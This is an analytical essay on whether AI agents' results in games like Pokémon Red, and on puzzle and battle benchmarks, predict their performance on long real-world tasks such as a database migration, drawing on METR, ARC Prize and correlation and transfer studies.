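ARC Prize makes a similar argument about its own puzzle games, which require players to recover from wrong assumptions. It expects agents at work to fail in the same ways when they face unfamiliar websites, internal tools and forms. ARC Prize has an interest in its benchmark's relevance, and its analysis of game replays included no agents at work.

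### Three separate abilities

Persistence means continuing to work toward a goal despite setbacks and loss of context. Error detection means noticing that an action has failed or that a belief is false. Error recovery means repairing the damage and changing course so that the task can continue. Defenders of game benchmarks often discuss the three together, but a model can have one without the others.

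Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes lacked persistence. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), by Lance Martin, describes an agent for long tasks in which the model finished too early as it neared the limit of its context window. Anthropic called this "context anxiety" and had the harness clear the window. Claude Opus 4.5 did not stop early, so clearing the window became unnecessary.

Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem in *Pokémon Red*. It quickly noticed when it was stuck but sometimes chose a poor remedy. When it had trouble in a dark cave called Rock Tunnel, it left to get a move that lights up caves, even though the harness already marked the walkable tiles and the light didn't help. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* thought it would have been better to carry on, and noticed that the model also walked back and forth between puzzles it could have solved one at a time.

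ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways on the same games. More persistence would have helped GPT-5.5 but harmed Opus 4.7, which tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories but had trouble committing to any. In a game about mirrored movement, it correctly described the mirror effect, then kept considering which familiar game it was playing.

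A simple model shows why detection matters so much in a long task. Suppose a player picks up a false belief that blocks all progress after every *w* steps of useful work, on average, and needs *s* steps to notice and correct it. The share of steps that are useful is

*w* / (*w* + *s*)

Engineers use the same formula to calculate the share of time a machine is running rather than under repair. If *w* is 2,000 and *s* is 500, 80 percent of the steps are useful, and a task that needs 30,000 useful steps takes 37,500. If *s* is 50,000, only about 4 percent are useful, and the same task takes 780,000. Without a deadline, a sufficiently persistent player finishes in both cases, but a company that wants its new database by the end of the month would get it only from the player whose *s* is 500.

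### What the notes contain

Martin uses Pokémon to show how Claude's note-taking changed. As noted earlier, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files after 14,000 steps and Opus 4.6 had ten, but the contents differed more than the number of files. Sonnet 3.5 wrote down what characters in the game told it, almost like a transcript. In one file, it wrote that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillar Pokémon, that only Weedle is poisonous, and that this was "crucial for future encounters and battles".

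Opus 4.6 wrote notes that would change what it did next, such as how to beat an opponent that puts Pokémon to sleep and that the bag holds at most 20 items. It also noted that a 20-tile stretch of one wall was solid, and recorded the step number at which it had confirmed this. The note about the wall is especially useful in a long task because a failed search leaves no trace in the game, so a model that has lost its context will search the same wall again unless it has a record.

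Some evidence suggests that the skill of choosing what to remember isn't limited to games. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, Anthropic let models summarize their own context as they worked. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent however much room it had for this. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent. Some of that gain may come from newer models being better at searching in general. But Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that extra room for memory does little for a model that is bad at choosing what to keep.

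Notes preserve false beliefs just as well as true ones. During the *FireRed* run, Fable 5 bumped into a ledge, found the gap, and wrote that ledges can only be crossed downward. According to qingze, that note survived dozens of context clearings, and the model never tried to climb a ledge again. The small model trusted its false note that all movement directions failed. It never recovered, and Hu abandoned the run.

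The two models used their notes in much the same way, and the only difference was whether the notes were true. Once the harness has cleared the context, the model no longer has the evidence behind a note, so it can't tell a wild guess from a careful finding unless it recorded how sure it was. In a later warning about notes, Hu therefore tells a model that concludes it is stuck to look at the screen again and take one concrete action.

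Deleting notes is also risky. Opus 4.6 once recorded what the floor switches in Victory Road look like, which helped it with later boulder puzzles. A viewer of the stream recalls in the comments on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* that the model then lost the note while tidying its memory.

### Weeks in Silph Co.

In *Pokémon Red*, the player has to get through Silph Co., a large office building with locked doors. The Card Key that opens them is lying on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 spent weeks rechecking the building's floors while wrongly assuming that items on the ground were worthless. On the rare occasions when it noticed the key, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character.

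The model spent just over 50,000 steps in the building, compared with 29,000 in the entire run before it. Poor vision was part of the problem, but the harness also put a small text label on characters and items. Then, on one trip, the model picked up the key for no apparent reason.

The false belief lasted because it kept the model from getting evidence against it. To learn that an item on the floor could matter, the model had to pick one up, which the belief gave it no reason to do. A simple estimate would have justified trying. If picking up an item takes ten steps and has a 1 percent chance of saving 5,000 steps, the expected saving is 50 steps, so it is worth trying even for a player who is 99 percent sure it will fail.

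Opus 4.5 then spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open some barriers and close others. It couldn't connect the switches with the barriers, and kept writing mistaken conclusions into its notes. These two buildings account for about 70 percent of the roughly 230,000 steps it had taken by the time it was working on Victory Road. A model that gave up easily would not have got through them, so persistence mattered, but it was making up for poor error detection.

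Opus 4.5 also recovered well from a mistake in the same run. In the Safari Zone, it left behind an item that it needed to trade for the move Strength, although it had mentioned the move earlier. When it discovered much later that it couldn't continue without Strength, it used its stored notes to find its way back and fetch the item quickly. Here it knew what it was missing, whereas in Silph Co. it had no clear sign of which belief was wrong.

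Newer models got through the two buildings faster. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road after about 30,000 steps in total, so it must have spent less than a fifth as long in them as Opus 4.5 did. Opus 4.7 narrowly lost to its rival at the end of the game, then bought healing items and won on a later attempt. But some of the improvement may come from recall. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that later Claude models knew from their training that there was a key on the fifth floor of Silph Co. A model that already knows where the key is doesn't need to question its beliefs about items to find it.

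### *Pokémon Red* and a database migration

Defenders argue that games share some demands with long jobs. Comparing a game with a specific job helps show which demands games leave out. Suppose a company gives an agent a month to move its billing program to a new database while customers keep paying their bills.

In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) timed people on software and research tasks, then measured the length of tasks that models could complete. Because their tasks were tidier than most real work, they defined 16 "messiness" factors and gave each task one point for every factor it had. These factors suit this comparison, so the table pairs seven features of long tasks with the closest ones. The judgements about the game and the migration are rough.

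| Feature | METR's messiness factor | *Pokémon Red* | Billing migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Scoring not fully explained | Become champion | Partly unstated, since nobody has listed every report that must still come out right |
| Feedback | No way provided to check the answer | Badges and opened doors confirm progress, with little in between | Tests cover part of the program, and a wrong invoice may surface weeks later |
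| Reset | Not easily resettable | Easy | Easy on a copy, hard once new payments have arrived |
| Irreversible errors | Irreversible mistakes available | Rare, and seldom decisive | Possible, such as lost payment records |
| Other people | Real-time coordination | None, since characters follow a script | Accountants, engineers and managers |
| Changing conditions | Dynamic environment | The world waits for the player | Other teams keep changing the program |
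| Automatic scoring | Not purely automatic scoring | The game records the win | People decide whether the result is good enough |

METR's definitions of these factors are more exact than their labels. A task has the irreversible mistakes factor if a worker at the 20th percentile of the field would have more than a 20 percent chance of permanently lowering the best achievable score during the first half of the work. *Pokémon Red* doesn't meet that definition if the score is whether the player finishes. The coordination factor covers other agents, services and parallel processes, so it only partly captures working with colleagues.

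*Red* fairly clearly has one of the 16 factors, because the player must gather information, though a model that remembers a guide has less to gather. The migration has about ten. It has most of those in the table, and it also comes from real life and requires judgement about what the company would find useful. It can also be hard to tell whether the agent caused a problem. If the program slows down on the last day of the month, the cause may be the new database or more customers than usual making payments.

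Games most closely match long real tasks in the feedback they provide, though game feedback is in one respect harder to use. Someone moving a database often gets an error message that identifies the faulty line. In Silph Co., the only sign that Opus 4.5 held a false belief was its lack of progress. A model that regularly escapes from such situations has shown that it can detect errors from weak evidence.

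Acting on feedback can also be riskier at work than in a game. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of simulated office, travel and finance tasks, includes cases where an operation that changes something returns an inconclusive reply. If the connection drops while an agent is booking a flight, the booking may already have gone through, and trying again may buy a second ticket. A Pokémon player who isn't sure whether a button press worked can usually press the button again without harm.

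For the argument about notes, the largest mismatch between the game and real work is that real conditions change. Opus 4.6 could write that a wall was solid and rely on that for the rest of the game, because walls in *Pokémon Red* don't move by themselves. In the migration, an accurate note can become false when another team adds a column to a table. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) identifies this as a particular weakness of long-running agents. The longer a task lasts, the more likely stored assumptions about a screen or a database are to be out of date, and small disturbances can then grow into larger failures. *Pokémon Red* does test whether a model can find beliefs that were wrong from the start, but it hardly tests whether the model rechecks its notes for facts that have since changed.

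*Pokémon Red* doesn't test work with other people. Understanding AI points out that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, and that sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing. A character in the game will repeat the same line indefinitely without getting annoyed, whereas an accountant may be on holiday, misremember a rule or disagree with a manager about it. Colleagues can also help, and asking one a single question might have ended the search in Silph Co. on its first day.

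### How much messiness lowers success

These mismatches matter only if models do worse on tasks that have the missing features. In a 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues found that they did. On one set of tasks, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length would predict. But models improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

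Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the result on the messier half of the tasks should have been the headline, since no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of them. This is a fair criticism of the main figure's realism, but it covers only models from early 2025 and earlier. The similar rate of improvement gives no reason to think that models will keep failing at messy tasks.

Applying the 8-point figure to the migration would be a mistake, because no task in the study scored above 8 out of 16 and the average was 3.2. The migration has nine more factors than *Red*, so the figure would imply a success rate about 73 points lower. Kwa and colleagues also chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the effect may be smaller for later models.

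One of their experiments shows how hard it is to predict what a model will find difficult. They took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34 percent to 50. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The vaguer question led it to search more widely.

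*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon*, a 2026 analysis of METR's tasks, used GPT-5.4 to rate each task on about 25 features, including whether an agent could easily check its work and recover from any mistake. It then tested whether these features explained why four newer models did better or worse on a task than its length predicted. The results were mostly null. Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, reached significance, and it did so barely and on one of three measures.

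Feedback and resets may still matter. As the author notes, METR's tasks are nearly all software tasks that a program can grade, so they may be too alike to reveal the effect. They are also short compared with the migration. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours.

Broader evidence suggests that feedback matters. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on several benchmarks, open-ended challenges and information from AI companies about their own use of agents. It concludes that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker when a task requires strategic judgement or predicting what an adversary will do.

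MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, shows how well models can do when a very long task is also tidy. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.7, the model that finished *Pokémon Red* in May, rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. It also cautions that contamination may have affected the benchmark's results. On one of the largest tasks, a model worked for 19 days without stopping, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

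So models can persist for weeks outside games. But in most rows of the table, MirrorCode is closer to *Pokémon Red* than to the migration. Epoch AI explains that the original program is a precise specification, and that hundreds or thousands of automatic tests check whether the copy produces exactly the same output. Nobody changes the program while the model is working, and the model has no colleagues to consult.

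Automatic tests can also miss what people care about. *METR research update* describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, on which agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because it had too few tests, the wrong formatting or poor overall quality. Games don't have this problem, since an agent that finishes *Pokémon Red* clumsily has still won.

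### Why failure can say more than success

The migration requires nearly everything that makes *Pokémon Red* hard as a long task, so a model that can't keep a goal or drop a false belief should struggle with both. The migration also requires much that the game leaves out, so being able to do these things meets only some of its requirements.

Invented figures show how lopsided this makes the evidence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has the persistence and error recovery that both tasks need. If it does, there is a 40 percent chance that it can also cope with the colleagues, changing conditions and unstated goals. It can't do the migration without persistence and error recovery, so its overall chance of being able to do it is 20 percent. If a win in the game raises the first figure to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to 36 percent. If a loss lowers the first figure to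 10 percent, the overall chance falls to 4 percent. No number of wins in such games could raise the overall chance above 40 percent, because the game doesn't test the other requirements.

The defenders' argument is much stronger for jobs that are mostly long and tidy, such as rebuilding a program against a full set of tests. For those jobs, the second figure might be 90 percent instead of 40, so a win would raise the chance of success from 45 to 81 percent.

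Failing at a game suggests that a model would fail at a job only if it failed for lack of an ability the job also requires. Relevant failures include failing for weeks to test whether items matter, and GPT-6 Astra's spending hours growing potatoes in *Minecraft* when it had a different goal. Failing to see a doorway is not relevant if the job involves no pictures.

Inferring error recovery from success has another weakness, because a model that is slow to detect its errors can still finish a game with no deadline if it persists. Opus 4.5 eventually left Silph Co., but a list of its badges doesn't show the weeks it lost there. Testers could learn more from a long run by counting the steps between the first clear evidence against a false belief and the point where the model drops it. A low count would be much better evidence of error recovery than finishing the game.

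How much such a figure matters depends on how closely people supervise the agent. The failure in Silph Co. is a strong reason not to use the model if the company would leave it alone with its billing data for a month. It is a weak reason if an engineer reads the agent's notes every morning, because a belief that would have lasted three weeks might then last a day.

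## Whether game scores predict performance on other tasks

Comparing *Pokémon Red* with a database migration can show that the two tasks are alike in some ways, but not that models good at one are good at the other. Showing that requires evidence of predictive validity, which is how well a test's scores predict results that matter outside the test. A driving test has predictive validity if people who do well on it later have fewer accidents, whether or not it feels like ordinary driving.

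Three kinds of evidence are relevant:

- Correlation: testers rank several models on a game and on another task, then check whether the rankings agree.
- Transfer: researchers train a model on a game and check whether it gets better at something else.
- Dissociation: a model does well at one task and badly at the other, so the two abilities can come apart.

Most of this evidence compares games with other benchmarks rather than with real-world work. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that researchers have validated few benchmarks, so a new test may agree with an old one that is itself invalid.

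### Two correlation studies

The *lmgame-Bench* researchers ranked eight models on their games and on 20 established benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, physics, coding, vision, language and puzzles. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

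This gives 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In their slides, the *lmgame-Bench* researchers describe the correlation between game scores and other reasoning benchmarks, including mathematics and code, as high. Scores on *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated strongly with mathematics and coding. *Candy Crush* scores correlated with coding, *Tetris* and *2048* scores with pattern puzzles, and *Ace Attorney* scores with language. The researchers left out *Super Mario Bros.* because its scores varied too much.

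Eight models are too few for a reliable answer. With eight, ρ must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If two rankings put the models in the same order except for one that is second in one ranking and seventh in the other, ρ is only 0.64. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks also gives 100 correlations, about five of which would be significant by chance if the games and benchmarks were unrelated.

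The *Sokoban* correlation may largely reflect the difference between reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other models. With the harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick all scored zero, while the five models that scored above zero were all reasoning models. Reasoning models also tend to be better at mathematics.

The researchers also tried to predict how the models ranked on each game from their ranks in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at 0.93 for *Sokoban* but only 0.25 for *2048*. Even 0.93 isn't strong evidence, because a formula with five weights and a constant can fit eight models closely by luck. On random data, an ordinary regression of this size would explain five sevenths of the variance on average, a correlation of about 0.85. The published weights suggest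 that the researchers ruled out negative values, which would lower the correlation expected by chance.

Karten and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that skill at Pokémon battles is "nearly orthogonal" to standard benchmarks, meaning almost unrelated to them. For 16 language models that had battled on their server, they compared each model's estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent with its scores in BenchPress, a table of public benchmark results.

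BenchPress is useful for comparing game scores with other scores because ordinary benchmarks overlap so much. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes a later version with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. In that version, two numbers per model explain over 90 percent of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share, and scores on five benchmarks predict the others with a typical error of about four points. In the version that Karten and colleagues used, two such numbers explained 91 percent of the variation in standard scores but only 27 percent of the variation in battling scores.

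"Nearly orthogonal" is still too strong, because the figures suggest a moderate relationship. The highest correlation between battling and any of the 49 benchmarks was 0.77, and the average absolute correlation was 0.45, compared with about 0.21 for unrelated rankings of 16 models. This comparison is rough because BenchPress has many gaps (the later version is only 23.3 percent full), so some correlations may cover fewer than 16 models and contain more noise. But 27 percent of the variation is also equivalent to a correlation of about 0.52.

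| | *lmgame-Bench* | Karten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games compared | Four puzzle games and a courtroom game | Pokémon battles |
| Opponent | None that adapts to the player | Another player, with a partly hidden team |
| Models | 8 | 16 |
| Benchmarks | 20 | 49 |
| Harness | Descriptions of the screen and a record of past moves | Game state as text, with an optional search of future moves |
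| Emphasis in the report | The strongest pairings | The average and the highest correlation |

Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. A puzzle with all its pieces in view resembles a mathematics problem more than a battle against someone who may be bluffing does. A harness that searches future moves can help a weak model more than a strong one, which can change the ranking. Reporting also explains part of the disagreement. If Karten and colleagues had reported only their strongest pairings, their result would have sounded much like the one from *lmgame-Bench*.

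Neither study covers the long playthroughs that made Pokémon famous as a test. Karten and colleagues used battle results in their correlation, not results from their *Emerald* runs, in which a model has to explore and keep notes for hours. The *lmgame-Bench* games don't involve exploring a large world either. So there is no comparable correlation for the ability people infer when a model finishes a game.

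A weak correlation with standard benchmarks doesn't necessarily count against a game. Many of those benchmarks ask separate questions with one answer each, and *APTBench* (2025) found that such general tests poorly predicted models' scores on agent benchmarks, where a model has to act over many turns. Karten and colleagues noticed that weaker models "panic" in Pokémon battles, following a small mistake with worse ones and losing games they could still have won. A test with independent questions can't reveal this behavior. A low correlation could therefore mean that battling measures something that matters in long tasks and that ordinary benchmarks miss, or that it measures something that matters only in Pokémon.

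### Allowing for general progress

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so almost any two tests will correlate if the sample spans enough time. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured this effect on a public leaderboard of 12 benchmarks. None was a game, but four were meant to represent paid or agentic work, including GDPval, a set of tasks from real occupations. Across 96 model configurations with complete scores, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores.

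A game score could therefore predict GDPval scores quite well without giving an employer any new information. Employers would want to know whether a test adds information beyond indicators of general capability, which *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) calls incremental validity. Those indicators are hard to improve on because they already predict much of a model's performance on work-related benchmarks. When Zhu predicted scores on each of the four such benchmarks, release timing and model scale explained 46 percent of the variation, and a plain average of scores on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77 percent.

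The partial correlation measures what a game adds. If *r* with two subscripts is the correlation between game score (*g*), work score (*w*) and general capability (*c*), taken in pairs, then the correlation between game and work with general capability held fixed is

(*r*gw − *r*gc *r*wc) / √((1 − *r*gc²)(1 − *r*wc²))

Zhu's 77 percent is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88 between general capability and work scores. Suppose a game correlates at 0.7 with general capability and at 0.6 with work. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.88, or about 0.62, between game and work scores. The partial correlation, controlling for general capability, is therefore slightly below zero, and the game score would add almost nothing to a prediction of work performance based on the model's other scores.

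In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), game scores passed a test like this, though only for predicting other games. The researchers wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games, so that models can't have memorized them. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches of 50 such games. The researchers then built three other card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. Ten models' strength in the betting games correlated at 0.95 with their combined strength in these six games. The correlation was 0.90 after controlling for the models' standing on LMArena, a general chatbot ranking, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.34 to 1.

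The negotiation and the market make this result more relevant to business than a puzzle would be. But each match was a single short deal, the model kept no memory of it afterward, and Shadarevian and colleagues leave agentic tasks to future work. Their result shows that skill in strategy games is partly separate from general capability and carries over to other strategy games, but not that it helps a model complete a month of work.

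### Training on games

A correlation can't show whether two tasks use the same skill, but training experiments can give some evidence. *lmgame-Bench* trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a simplified *Sokoban* and another on a simplified *Tetris*. It rewarded success in the games, then tested both copies on other tasks.

| Task | Before training | After *Sokoban* | After *Tetris* |
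|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, same board size | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| *Tetris*, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), 2D layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop (a simulated online store) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

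Training on *Sokoban* helped most with tasks laid out on a grid. It made no difference when the researchers described the same block-stacking problems in words, so the model may have become better at reading grids rather than at planning. The researchers say the training did not transfer to mathematics or coding. That is accurate for mathematics, but both copies of the model got worse at database queries.

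The best evidence for transfer to agentic work is the gain on WebShop, where a model browses pages and buys a suitable product. Some of that gain may come from learning a response format. The researchers report in their slides that asking the model to write its thoughts between markers changed its scores significantly even before training. They checked that trained models outperformed an untrained model prompted this way on 2D Blocksworld, but don't mention such a check for WebShop.

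*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that training on *Sokoban* made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model, worse at WebShop. The success rate of one version, which had already practiced on WebShop, fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent. A second version, which had learned from a broader set of examples that included WebShop, fell from 38.3 to 34.0 percent.

The two studies are compatible. Qwen had little WebShop skill to lose, and practice at acting over many turns may have helped it. Llama had already learned WebShop, and later training on something else partly erased that skill. A leading model in 2026 is more like Llama, since it already has a lot of skill to lose.

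Liu and colleagues also found that resemblance between tasks was a poor guide to transfer. They trained other copies on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and tested them on SciWorld, which involves similar handling of objects in a laboratory. Success on SciWorld fell from 18.0 to 10.0 percent after training on chores, but only to 13.0 percent after training on *Sokoban*. Liu and colleagues think transfer depended on how much information the model had to process and how far ahead it had to plan. They tested the first idea by adding irrelevant text to the *Sokoban* descriptions during training. With the added text, the first version of Llama kept a 24.8 percent success rate on WebShop, compared with 15.0 percent without it. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only four training environments, but it counts against judging a game by how closely it resembles office work.

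Apart from the database queries, these experiments didn't test office or coding work. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains models on many text games but tests transfer on reasoning puzzles. These studies also measure whether training on games improves performance on other tasks, not whether a model's game score predicts that performance. The results suggest that training on a game can make scores in that game a worse predictor. *Sokoban* training doubled Qwen's score in the game, but its score on database queries fell by nearly a third, so anyone who used *Sokoban* scores to choose between the trained and untrained copies for database work would have picked the worse one.

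### A leading coding model that could not finish *Pokémon Red*

Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the leading coding models of late 2025, but it never finished *Pokémon Red*. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had already finished *Pokémon Blue*, though with more help from its harness. Choosing a coding model by Pokémon results would have favored Gemini 2.5 Pro over Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5 also made odd mistakes in the game that are hard to reconcile with how well it codes. According to a regular viewer of the stream, it never worked out that walking in front of an opponent starts a fight, and it treated these fights as random. Several differences between programming and playing the game could explain the gap, and where else the weakness would appear depends on which difference is responsible.

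| Difference | Programming | The stream | Where the weakness would reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Mostly pictures | Work that involves reading a screen |
| Feedback | Error messages and tests | Little between milestones | Work that nobody can check quickly |
| Supervision | Often a person who corrects the notes | Almost none | Work the model does alone |
| Practice | Heavy training by developers | No known training | Unfamiliar work |

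The failure should worry an employer more if the job shares whichever of these conditions caused it, but the stream alone doesn't show which of them did.

The harness may also explain part of the gap. When Karten and colleagues ran models in popular coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, the models lost track of their progress in *Emerald*, although the same models succeeded in a harness designed for the game. Newer models seem to depend less on such a harness. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in OpenCode, a general coding tool. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*, while Kimi K3 stalled around the point where the player receives the Pokédex. The two studies used different games, so comparing them doesn't directly measure improvement.

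A system can also play a game well but be unable to do other tasks. The specialized neural networks that won the *Emerald* competition can't write a report or fix a program. A game score can help predict performance at work only if the player is a general-purpose model.

A single model that does useful long work but can't finish a children's game is enough to show that failing the game doesn't rule out such work. Models that do badly in games could still tend to do worse at work. Suppose scores in games and at work both follow a bell curve, and a model is at the 10th percentile in games. If the scores correlate at 0.45, the average that Karten and colleagues found between battling and benchmarks, the model has about a 26 percent chance of being better than average at work. If they correlate at 0.77, the chance is about 6 percent. Nobody knows which correlation is closer to the one between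 long games and real jobs.

Game scores may also be more useful for comparing successive generations of models than for comparing competing models. Successive Claude models have improved at both *Pokémon Red* and programming, so ranking models released a year apart by their game scores would probably put them in the right order. But customers usually choose among models available in the same month, and the Opus 4.5 case suggests that ranking those models by game scores can be badly wrong.

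### The study that nobody seems to have done

Searches in early December 2026 found no study that compares the same models' results in games with their results in paid or professional work. Epoch AI has published *Slay the Spire* results and a test of models on its own staff's tasks, but the staff test covered only six models, so a rank correlation between the two would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

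A useful study would choose its games and fix the number of runs before anyone saw a result. It would include at least one long game with a hidden map, because the existing correlations don't cover that kind of play. It would also need games that aren't described in the models' training data. Fujinuma and colleagues offer a good approach, which is to pair famous games with obscure open-source ones of the same type, such as Pokémon with *Tuxemon*.

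The score should measure more than whether the model finished. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all won the first badge, but they took about 160,000, 283,000 and 477,000 frames of game time, compared with about 40,000 for the human record. A study that recorded only the badge would treat the three models as equal. Every model should play in the same harness, ideally one similar to the harness it would use at work. Each should play both with and without a text description of the screen.

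The researchers would then give the same models real assignments that take days or weeks. Professionals who don't know which model did the work would judge whether it was good enough to use. Coding benchmarks would not be a safe substitute for these assignments, if the title of *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) is right. Some assignments should involve colleagues, changing conditions and mistakes that the model can't undo, because *Pokémon Red* leaves these out.

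A study could follow Zhu's approach by predicting the work results from release date and general benchmark scores, then adding the game scores and checking whether the predictions improve for held-out models. It would need about 37 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.45 at the 5 percent level. To have the same chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 after controlling for general capability, it would need about 86, and closely related models from the same company don't count as fully independent. Paying professionals to judge weeks of work from 86 models would be expensive, which may be one reason nobody has done it.

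A smaller study could still test whether failure in games predicts performance on other tasks better than success does. A single correlation would hide that difference, so the study would sort models into those that did well and those that did badly in the games, then count how many in each group did acceptable work. If nearly all the poor players also did poor work, while the good players had mixed results, a game would be useful for ruling models out but not for choosing among the rest.
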